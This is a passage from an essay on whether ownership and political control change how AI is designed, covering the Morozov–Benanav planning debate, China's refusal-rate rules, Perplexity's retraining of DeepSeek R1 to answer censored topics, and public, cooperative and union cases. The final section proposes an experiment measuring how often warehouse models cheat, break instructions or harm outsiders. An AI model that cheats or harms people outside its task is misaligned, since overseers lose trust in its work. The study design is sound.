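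Feenberg's best example is the steamboat boiler. Explosions killed thousands of Americans before Congress imposed stricter safety rules in 1852. Engineers had known for years how to build safer boilers, but the owners had not wanted to pay for them. After the law, safety became part of what people meant by a boiler. The boats stayed privately owned throughout, so the example supports political control over design better than common ownership.

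One weakness of the idea is that anyone can call a technology ambivalent without saying how else it could be developed. The claim can be tested only if someone describes the alternative design, as Noble could with record-playback.

### Morozov and Benanav on planning

Many socialists have treated computers as Lenin treated Taylor's system. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. Boettke (2023) quotes this passage and objects that the promise holds only if the technology can do this. More recently, Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that socialists need only adapt the planning tools of Walmart and Amazon. Aaron Benanav rejected this in Logic Mag because such tools optimize for the most output from the fewest resources, and a socialist society would want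 other things as well.

Benanav's own plan gives people credits to spend on consumption and gives firms separate points to spend on production. Firms can't turn leftover points into personal income or keep them for future investment. Elected boards of workers, consumers, technical experts and others decide which large projects get funds. A public database, the Data Matrix, shows how much energy, free time or care people would probably give up for each choice.

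In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov criticises Benanav's plan for still treating technology as a neutral instrument, which boards direct from outside towards values that people have settled elsewhere. He argues that people discover what a chatbot is for by using it, and that using it changes what they want. A board could order AI to be fair, private and energy-efficient, and the result might still feel "designed over our heads". Morozov would prefer many experiments, such as a city that runs open models under rules set by residents, or artists and archivists who build models for endangered languages.

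Benanav replied in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that his approach requires "neither treating technology as neutral nor assuming that values must be settled in advance". He writes that "experimentation and political selection are not alternatives". A school could try out existing AI tools without asking any board. If it then wanted a system for the whole district at 20 to 30 million points, somebody would have to choose which projects to fund, because three to five of that size would use up a yearly education budget of 100 million.

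In his rejoinder, *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov says he was objecting to alienation and never claimed that boards would slow innovation. He admits that he has offered a "mood board" where Benanav wants blueprints.

Benanav makes the stronger argument about money, because a city that trains its own model can't spend the same funds on insulation. His remark that AI agents have yet to be delivered is out of date, which weakens his case for putting green energy first but not his point about scarcity. Morozov is more specific about how the AI itself would be designed. He suggests training data that communities select themselves and interfaces that encourage inquiry instead of attachment, and someone could build and test both.

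Leif Weatherby responds to both men in *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, and doubts that either has understood the problem. He argues that AI embodies capitalism's way of making decisions, which is optimisation, and that the obvious job for it to replace is the chief executive's. If he is right, new owners who took over the software would also take over that way of making decisions.

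### Chinese rules and open weights

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard set numerical tests for this. Developers had to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on a random sample from each list, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second.

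The state thus decides what a model must refuse, and firms adjust their data, training and filters to comply. Most other parts of development, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, would be familiar to an American engineer. Demarty (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, attributes the low training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to routine optimisation that American firms had not bothered to try. American limits on chip exports gave Chinese firms a strong reason, unrelated to socialism, to do this work.

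Anyone can download R1's weights, which also allows a rough test of how deeply the political rules are built into the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity trained it further on about 40,000 prompts about subjects censored in China. The new version answered questions that the original avoided, and in Perplexity's tests it was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as before. It seems that another company can replace the state's rule cheaply and keep the expensive part of the model.

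China is a poor test of common ownership because a hedge fund backs DeepSeek and Alibaba has shareholders. China also removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, so a chatbot that upholds official values would be unlikely to help the warehouse worker with her message.

Open weights give control to whoever downloads them, whether they use it well or badly. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* (2024) describes models as products of capitalist social relations, but warns that open development also lets people build harmful models on purpose.

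A political group can also give AI a new purpose. WSWS (2025), a Trotskyist website, defends its tool Socialism AI as a way for workers to learn from the history of the Marxist movement. Like Lenin, it judges a tool by what workers can do with it.

### Public and cooperative AI

Switzerland provides a closer comparison. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained using a public supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same figures as Meta's Llama 3.

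The Swiss team documented its training data and enabled others to reconstruct it. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when it already had older copies of their pages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English. Meta has not opened its training data in this way. The developers therefore differed in what they took and what they disclosed, as the argument about extraction would lead us to expect. Their models' basic design, training method and dependence on Nvidia's chips were much the same. Swiss and European law may explain the Swiss team's restraint just as well as public ownership does.

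Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, resembles Morozov's archivists. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days from people who wanted to keep their language alive. It used the recordings and free software from Mozilla to build speech recognition. Others may use the data only for projects that benefit Māori. The community gained control over the data and how it is used, but the technique came from California.

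Few cooperatives of data workers exist to judge by, but Karya, a nonprofit in India, has some of the same aims. In 2023 it paid at least $5 an hour, far above local wages, and promised workers royalties when it resold their data. This gives workers more of the money, but Karya's clients include large technology companies, which still decide what data they need and what to build with it. Better pay might also produce better data, which could improve a model without necessarily changing what it is for.

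### What the Hollywood unions won

Hollywood is the reverse of the Soviet case, because the studios kept their owners but lost some control over the work. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms the Writers Guild of America won after its 2023 strike. A studio can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees.

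A studio also can't generate a screenplay and then pay a writer only for rewriting it. Suppose a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000. Without this rule, a free draft from a chatbot would save the studio $60,000. With the rule it saves nothing, because the writer gets the fee for a first draft. The contract still allows studios to use the machine, but it removes the saving that, under Marx's rule, leads owners to buy one.

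Later bargaining added less. WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had ratified a new contract by 4,282 votes to 456. The contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds that, according to WGA, studios must notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The new clause gives the union no veto, though the union still reserves the right to argue that such training is illegal or breaks the contract. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the contract's length a notable concession. The contract runs until May 2030, and AI will probably change a good deal before then.

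The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got stronger contract language about performers generated entirely by AI. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers say they don't intend to use such a performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They have to notify the union and bargain, and if the two sides can't agree, the union can seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to define it.

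| Case | Who decides | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chatbots | the state sets limits, firms do the rest | refusals and filters | basic technique, competition for profit |
| Open-weight models | the developer, then whoever downloads them | later training and use | the original training |
| Apertus | public institutions | choice of text, disclosure | design, training method, chips |
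| Te Hiku Media | a Māori broadcaster | purpose, access to data | speech recognition technique |
| Karya | a nonprofit and its clients | pay and royalties | clients' control of the product |
| Hollywood contracts | studios, within limits set by bargaining | credit, pay, the right to refuse AI | ownership and the models |

### A fair comparison

In all of these cases, other factors vary along with control. A better test would give ten worker-owned and ten investor-owned warehouses the same open-weight model and the same budget, and let each adapt the model to plan shifts. Researchers would record what goals each warehouse gave the model and who could overrule the schedule. They would also measure the pace of work, hours, injuries, and how often the model broke its instructions or harmed people outside the firm.

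The number of owners would matter more than the number of trials. Researchers could easily run each model the roughly 550 times needed to reliably distinguish a cheating rate of 4% from one of 8%, but runs of one cooperative's model are evidence about only that cooperative. Cooperatives may also attract unusual members or work in unusual trades, so researchers would need to match the warehouses carefully.

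If the cooperatives sought and got shorter hours but their models cheated as often as the investors' models, control would have changed the goals and the work but not the cheating. If the cooperatives drove themselves as hard as the investors drove their employees, competition for customers would be a better explanation than ownership. The strong claim that relations of production shape the technology itself would have support only if the cooperatives developed a working design that the investors had a reason not to adopt.
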